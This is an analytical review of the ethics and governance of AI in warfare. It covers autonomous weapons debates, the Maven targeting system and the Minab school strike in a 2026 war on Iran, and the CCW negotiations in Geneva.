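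The criticism of ethics as identity is hard to dispute, since believing in one's own virtue is no evidence that the next strike will be ethical. The criticism of ethics as code needs more care, because the law of armed conflict is itself a set of rules, and Renic and Schwarz grant that it exists because soldiers' judgment has so often failed. Ethics as code goes wrong when people treat compliance with the rules as the whole of ethics. Attention to civilian experience does not settle every choice of weapon either, as Wood's example of the command centre shows.

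### Maven and the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir. It descends from Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017 to speed up the use of AI in military intelligence, according to CIGI's *AI at War*. Maven is a decision-support system, not an AWS, and identifies potential targets by analysing data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. Renic, Schwarz and Pamuk published their pieces in 2023 and did not discuss this kind of system, so applying their arguments to this war extends them beyond the cases they considered.

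O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month. Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes. The first day's rate was about one target every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war, so the rate does not show that anybody approved a target in 86 seconds.

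On the same day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline overstates the findings it relays, which list over-reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staff cuts. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the basic problem was that the site had changed and nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September 2026 report *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

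Palantir may be right, but that would not answer Renic and Schwarz's argument. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. That is close to what Kelman's account of routinization would predict, in which every step works and nobody stops to ask about the building. The devaluation of targets fits less well, because nobody seems to have classed the children as enemies. The record described a military site, and the people who relied on it did not know the children were there.

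Smith's distinction fits even better. Software can process a record perfectly without any concern for whether the record is still accurate. But the officers who approved the strike had the capacity for that concern and did not use it in time, which is Pamuk's point about human judgment. A defender of AWS could go further and argue that a weapon able to recognise children in a playground would have been better than a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates. That argument leaves open whether such a weapon would work reliably.

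The staff cuts suggest a different explanation. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap around AI results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, and that the danger is leaders using the machine's output as a "moral car wash". If so, the Pentagon could have kept Maven and prevented the strike by paying more people to check its records. Renic and Schwarz could reply that armies buy these systems for speed, and careful checking slows them down. That is a good reply, but it shows that institutions are strongly tempted to skimp on checking, not that the harm is inherent in the technology.

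There is little evidence so far that such software spares civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced it. The rise may have had other causes, but the analysis found no evidence of the reduction in harm on which the humanitarian case for these systems rests.

### From the battlefield to the war room

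A month before the attack on Iran, the journal *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* published a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, with 13 research articles. Its introduction, *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), describes two ways AI could affect that decision. An automated defence might start a conflict by itself, for example by answering a cyberattack, or a decision-support system might advise leaders who still make the choice. Erskine and Miller worry less about machines escaping control than about leaders who mistake fluent output for careful deliberation and hand over responsibility. They also hold that today's language models cannot deliberate at all. That claim is more contestable, but their worry does not depend on it, because leaders could also defer too much to a system that gives good advice.

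In the same issue, Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, considers whether AI could help states apply the just war principle that they should not fight without a reasonable prospect of success. Renic admits that humans have a dismal record of judging this, and that software free of grievance and groupthink might help leaders reject wars they cannot win. But the data are poor, morale and luck are hard to measure, and success means something different in each war. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state.

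His deeper concern is that leaders will stop asking what success means. A good system would have correctly predicted a quick NATO victory in Libya in 2011, but the country then fell apart politically. Renic wants leaders to have a "tragic sensibility", an acceptance that foresight has limits and that some injustices have no military remedy. He gives no evidence that advice from AI weakens this quality, and a well-designed system could remind leaders of Libya. The war on Iran does offer an example of the confusion he fears. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems generate as many valuable targets as possible but do not assess whether more strikes bring victory, and that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory.

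## Whether to ban or regulate, and who should govern AI

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, when France called and chaired an informal meeting of experts. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Members can add protocols on particular weapons, as they did for lasers, but they decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

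*Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2016) reports on the third meeting, which Germany chaired in April 2016 and 95 states attended. Jeangène Vilmer wrote one version for the website of *Ethics & International Affairs*, where he had discussed in March 2015 whether states should ban killer robots. That version describes little progress. The main topics had been the same for three years: definition, human control, responsibility and the legal review of new weapons. Canada saw no use in debating the meaning of autonomy out of context, and many other states also wanted to move on to something more concrete.

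Wallach (2023), in *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?*, recalls that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in Geneva in 2015. By the next year all parties were using it, but for very different things, so the shared wording did not help much. Wendell Wallach was co-director of the Carnegie Council's Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative. The Council, not the journal, published his article, which urges governance of autonomous weapons. A note at the end attributes the views to him alone.

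### The 2023 roundtable

Josephine Jackson organised the journal's roundtable on these weapons in fall 2023. The issue's *Contributors* page lists her as a policy analyst in the office of the US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and a mentor to the Carnegie Council's ethics fellows. In her introduction, *Mapping the lethal autonomous weapons debate*, Jackson (2023) treats the CCW as both vital to global governance and a symptom of failing cooperation. In 2022 a majority of the CCW's 125 members asked for limits on killer robots. The United States, Russia and China, which were all developing such weapons, opposed any restriction.

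Jackson favours pluralism, by which she means combining military, technical, legal and ethical expertise and continuing to use legal mechanisms such as the CCW. But collecting perspectives is not a way of choosing between them, and one contributor, the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, says outright that she is not trying to bridge the gap. The contributors are also a narrower group than the word "global" suggests. All seven work in the United States or Britain, four of them in or around American defence.

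### The case against a ban

David Deptula is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who planned the air attacks of Desert Storm, and the journal lists him as dean of the Mitchell Institute of Aerospace Studies. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula (2023) starts from the fact that autonomy in weapons is old and common. His examples include homing air-to-air missiles, the Javelin anti-tank missile, the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome.

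He expects more autonomy to save civilians. With better sensors and processing, an attacker can use a smaller explosive charge, or none. When he commanded the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999, Iraqi forces placed air defences next to legally protected sites, and he had his pilots hit the defences with inert bombs. An uncrewed aircraft can also circle for a long time before anyone has to decide, and software does not get tired or hungry. He adds that faster targeting should end wars sooner.

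He thinks a ban would be counterproductive because Russia and China would carry on regardless. He compares opting out to giving up combat aircraft. He would rely on deterrence, including cheap uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside piloted ones, and on confidence-building measures such as visible testing. He also accepts shared international guidelines and the existing law of war.

The inert bombs show that precision can spare civilians, which is not in dispute, but people chose both the targets and the bombs, and a piloted aircraft was precise enough. Deptula also argues that AWS cannot be indiscriminate, since by definition they select targets. But a weapon must select the right targets, and one that selected every man carrying a metal tube could select the wrong ones.

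Wallach answers the argument from deterrence. During the Cold War, he writes, missile submarines near the Arctic left Soviet leaders too little time to tell whether they were under attack, which made automatic retaliation more tempting. He imagines a commander who launches an autonomous drone with an 87 percent chance of success, unaware that it also has a 1 percent chance of setting off a wider conflict. The numbers are invented, but the example is relevant because Deptula's benefits all come from strikes that go as planned. Deptula concedes that AWS could cause an arms race or make crises less stable, but he doubts that treaties would help. Wallach also says he has little confidence in a ban, because compliance is so hard to verify.

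### The case for a ban

O'Connell, a professor of law and international peace studies at the University of Notre Dame, argues in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* that security depends on respect for law. In her view, the most basic legal rules, including the prohibition of force between states and the right to life, come from natural law, the theory that some moral principles bind everyone regardless of what governments agree. She concludes that states cannot reinterpret these rules to permit a new weapon.

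O'Connell calls a learning system a black box because even its programmers cannot predict its decisions. A weapon that an army sends after ISIS might "learn" to attack Iranian protesters, because Iran's government also calls them terrorists and they would look similar in much of the data. She argues that states must therefore treat such weapons as potentially indiscriminate. The machine might also attack where there is no war. The UN Charter lets states use force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack, and O'Connell complains that the Geneva talks, which are about conduct within war, do not address this question. Deptula does not address it either, as his figures of merit are all about the battlefield.

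O'Connell would object to AWS even if engineers solved the black box problem, because a machine has no conscience. She compares killing by AWS to the robotic slaughter of cattle, a concern similar to Renic and Schwarz's about systematic killing. She argues that respect for human dignity requires a person to be present at the decision to kill. She endorses the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's conditions for meaningful human control: the operator must understand the situation around a specific attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, have time to think, and be able to call the attack off. She recognises that these conditions amount to a ban on autonomous systems. The Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which she thinks falls short of a commander's legal duty.

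O'Connell's claim about unpredictability seems right for a weapon that keeps learning after launch and can override the limits in its programming. But an army can freeze the software before launch. The weapon will still make mistakes that nobody foresaw, though it won't learn to target a new class of enemies. O'Connell quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel in support, but he condemns only the *unrestricted* use of a "completely unpredictable" weapon, and Deptula doesn't defend that.

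The argument from conscience does not depend on any of this. Its weak point is her claim that a decision to kill is more respectful to the victim if a person makes it, even a severely disturbed one, than if a machine does. This is hard to believe when the person is a soldier enjoying a massacre.

O'Connell and Deptula also have different weapons in mind. O'Connell describes weapons that roam in search of targets without regard to time, place or human oversight, while Deptula's examples include a gun mounted on a ship. A treaty could ban most of the weapons she describes and still allow most of those he lists. The hard cases are weapons that fall between the two, such as an armed drone that searches a few streets for an hour.

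On enforcement, Deptula says that major combatants often ignore existing restrictions. O'Connell answers that a state that deploys a banned weapon breaks the law, and that novelty is no defence. She is right about the law, but that doesn't stop a state from deploying the weapon. She also thinks existing law already prohibits AWS, so an express ban would mainly educate engineers and buyers. That may answer Dill's puzzle about drones, which is that a new norm seems redundant if it matches existing law. But education is a small benefit from a treaty that the main producers would probably refuse to join. Sparrow's case for a treaty, which rests on public revulsion, at least gives the ban a purpose beyond education.

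### Rules that engineers can follow

In *Toward a Balanced Approach*, Arun Seraphin and Wilson Miles think that workable regulation is possible if the people who write the rules talk to engineers and soldiers early and often. Seraphin is executive director of the Emerging Technologies Institute in Virginia, where Miles is an associate research fellow. The National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body, holds the copyright to their essay.

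Their example of failure is the US government's October 2014 pause in funding for new "gain-of-function" research, which includes work on how changes to a pathogen affect its ability to cause disease. The term was so broad that the pause also covered studies of vaccines against seasonal flu. Reviewers later found that only a small part of the research needed special oversight, and the pause ended after three years. Their example of success is the F-35 fighter, whose programme office brings together technical, military and policy staff from the partner countries. Export versions have a larger radar signature, to protect American stealth technology, and Norway's have a drag chute for icy runways.

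Seraphin and Miles also interviewed twelve experts, who described three problems for anyone drafting a treaty. Engineers have no clear technical boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Autonomy arrives gradually through software updates, so regulators should not expect to receive a new "autonomous system" for approval. And there is no method of inspecting a weapon for compliance once it is in service. This supports Deptula's doubts about a ban, but it counts equally against his guidelines, since nobody could check whether a state was following those either.

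Their recommendations are mostly for the Pentagon. It should exchange staff with industry and universities, and fund research into explainable AI and faster ways for operators to take back control. Mixed teams should write different rules for peacekeeping and for high-intensity combat. The US government should also discuss ethical use with rivals, partners and companies.

O'Connell would reject the idea of balance, because she does not see the law as an interest to weigh against military requirements. The F-35 is also a poor test of restraint, because everyone in that office wanted the aircraft. Its success shows that dialogue helps allies agree on a product. The flu research is a better example, since a ban that defines autonomy carelessly could easily prohibit the Phalanx.

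A definition can also be too narrow, as Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argued in the journal in 2021 (recounted in Lang 2023, *Regulating Weapons*). Britain's defence ministry called systems autonomous only if they were capable of "higher level intent and direction", which let it treat many weapons as not autonomous. Amoroso and Tamburrini preferred the more usual American definition. They wanted people to act as a fail-safe in morally complex situations, to protect the dignity of those under attack, and to be "accountability attractors", so that somebody always answers for what the weapon does.

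### Who answers for a killing

In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, Esther Reed, professor of theological ethics at the University of Exeter, asks how anyone could be held accountable for killings with lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in war. She starts from the premise that whenever someone is killed, people are entitled to demand an account of it from other people. She finds this demand in the Hebrew Bible, the Qur'an and human rights law, among other places.

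Reed thinks the existing forms of accountability fall short. Singling out one agent is hard because decisions about how the weapon behaves are made at stages ranging from procurement and design to the review after a mission. Formal investigation and review, which she calls forensic accountability, is unreliable. Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but most have no mechanism to do this. Political accountability fails at the CCW, where a few states can prevent binding rules. Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, told an interviewer that some of these states want the process to break down and that "the CCW mode of work allows them to prevail."

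She proposes adding "imputed accountability", which attributes a violation to a person or organisation that is liable for it but may not have committed it. The law already does something similar when it holds managers liable for workplace accidents because they failed to ensure safety.

The obvious difficulty is fairness. Under the rule O'Connell quotes, commanders are responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew, or had reason to know, about them. An officer whose weapon does something nobody predicted may not meet that condition, and convicting her anyway would mean punishing someone who was not at fault. Making her government pay compensation instead would avoid this. Reed leaves open who would impute responsibility, and she admits that a credible mechanism would not be easy to achieve. A state that refuses to join a treaty on AWS is unlikely to submit to a body that assigns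 blame for what these weapons do.

### Who makes the rules

Anthony Lang, a professor in the School of International Relations at the University of St Andrews, is sceptical of formal bans. Popes condemned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, but armies kept using it until gunpowder weapons replaced it. He concludes that how people make rules matters as much as what the rules contain.

Lang takes from Aristotle the ideas that good character depends on living under good laws, and that lawmakers need to learn from argument among people with different experience as well as from strict deduction. He sees the CCW as the closest thing to a legislature for these weapons, since it meets regularly and its expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. He would bring in organisations such as Article 36, people from Pakistan and Yemen who have lived under drone strikes, and the operators of the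 weapons. He concedes that states are unlikely to adopt this soon.

Article 36 was already at the talks, though, and had supplied their most popular phrase. Moyes's complaint shows the limits of taking part, because adding participants does not remove any state's veto. Testimony from victims might still help by making it harder for delegates to keep the discussion abstract.

Lang also says that many of the strongest criticisms of AWS come from virtue ethics, which judges character, rather than from moral theories about rules or results. O'Connell's essay in the same roundtable is a counterexample, as it relies on rules throughout. Sparrow's article is arguably another, because it takes its idea of respect from Nagel's absolute rules, though Lang counts it as support for his claim.

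### Geneva in November 2026

Lang passed over the UN General Assembly because its resolutions are not binding and China's vote counts the same as Luxembourg's. On 22 December 2023, three weeks after his essay appeared, the Assembly called for a rigorous study of autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*, 152 states voted in favour, and Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against.

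The decision still lay with the CCW, which had 128 members when it met in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set that year as the deadline for launching negotiations, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to begin them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that delegates instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The softened agreement commits no one to binding rules.

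This outcome most resembles Lang's position. States will keep deliberating in the CCW, though without the victims and operators he wanted to add, and they have not settled whether the result will be law. Deptula could accept the result if it is a set of guidelines. O'Connell could still get her ban, though the consensus rule makes that unlikely. There is no evidence that the roundtable influenced any delegation. Reed's diagnosis has proved the most accurate, because the states that did not want binding rules again prevented a commitment to them.

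A treaty might also miss much of the software armies already use. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the description of AWS in the expert group's draft would not cover decision-support systems for targeting, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Maven is also a decision-support system.

### AI governance beyond weapons

Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the UN expert group on autonomous weapons before he wrote *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* for the journal's 2019 roundtable on AI and global affairs. He wrote that armies want AI because it promises fast, accurate force that commanders can adjust to political aims as a conflict goes on. For politicians, he added, the only risk would seem to be "mangled metal and fried computers". He asked whether states could limit the spread of such weapons, as they had fitfully done with nuclear arms, and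 thought confidence-building would have to include more countries than the United States and China.

Some of that confidence-building has happened. Wallach reports that delegates from more than 60 countries attended a summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023, and that the United States released a political declaration on the subject, though it made no concrete reference to AWS. Controls have lagged behind, as the Geneva decision shows. The promised accuracy has also proved less valuable than it sounds, since the missiles at Minab relied on an outdated record.

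Of the other essays in that issue, Roff's still has support among writers on weapons, since both Reed and O'Connell assume that a machine cannot be held responsible for a killing. Livingston and Risse's question about superintelligent machines seemed remote in 2019 but seems much less so now, and diplomats in Geneva are still working on the far narrower problem of weapons.

Hendrik Schopmans and Jelena Cupać's 2021 essay, *Engines of Patriarchy*, draws attention to a growing illiberal backlash inside international organisations, according to the summary in the Carnegie Council's *Just Out* (2021). The backlash is a political obstacle for these organisations, which had begun to turn a consensus on ethical AI into rules and standards. The essay's main case is gender equality, since governments that resist it elsewhere in the UN system have good reason to resist it in rules on AI.

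Schopmans and Cupać were right about the backlash, although their prediction looked too pessimistic at first. In November 2021, a month after the issue came out, UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI with a chapter on gender. But in 2025 the United States declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris, told federal agencies to avoid models that promote "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and announced that it would leave UNESCO. Schopmans and Cupać had expected the backlash to happen inside international organisations, not through a government leaving one.
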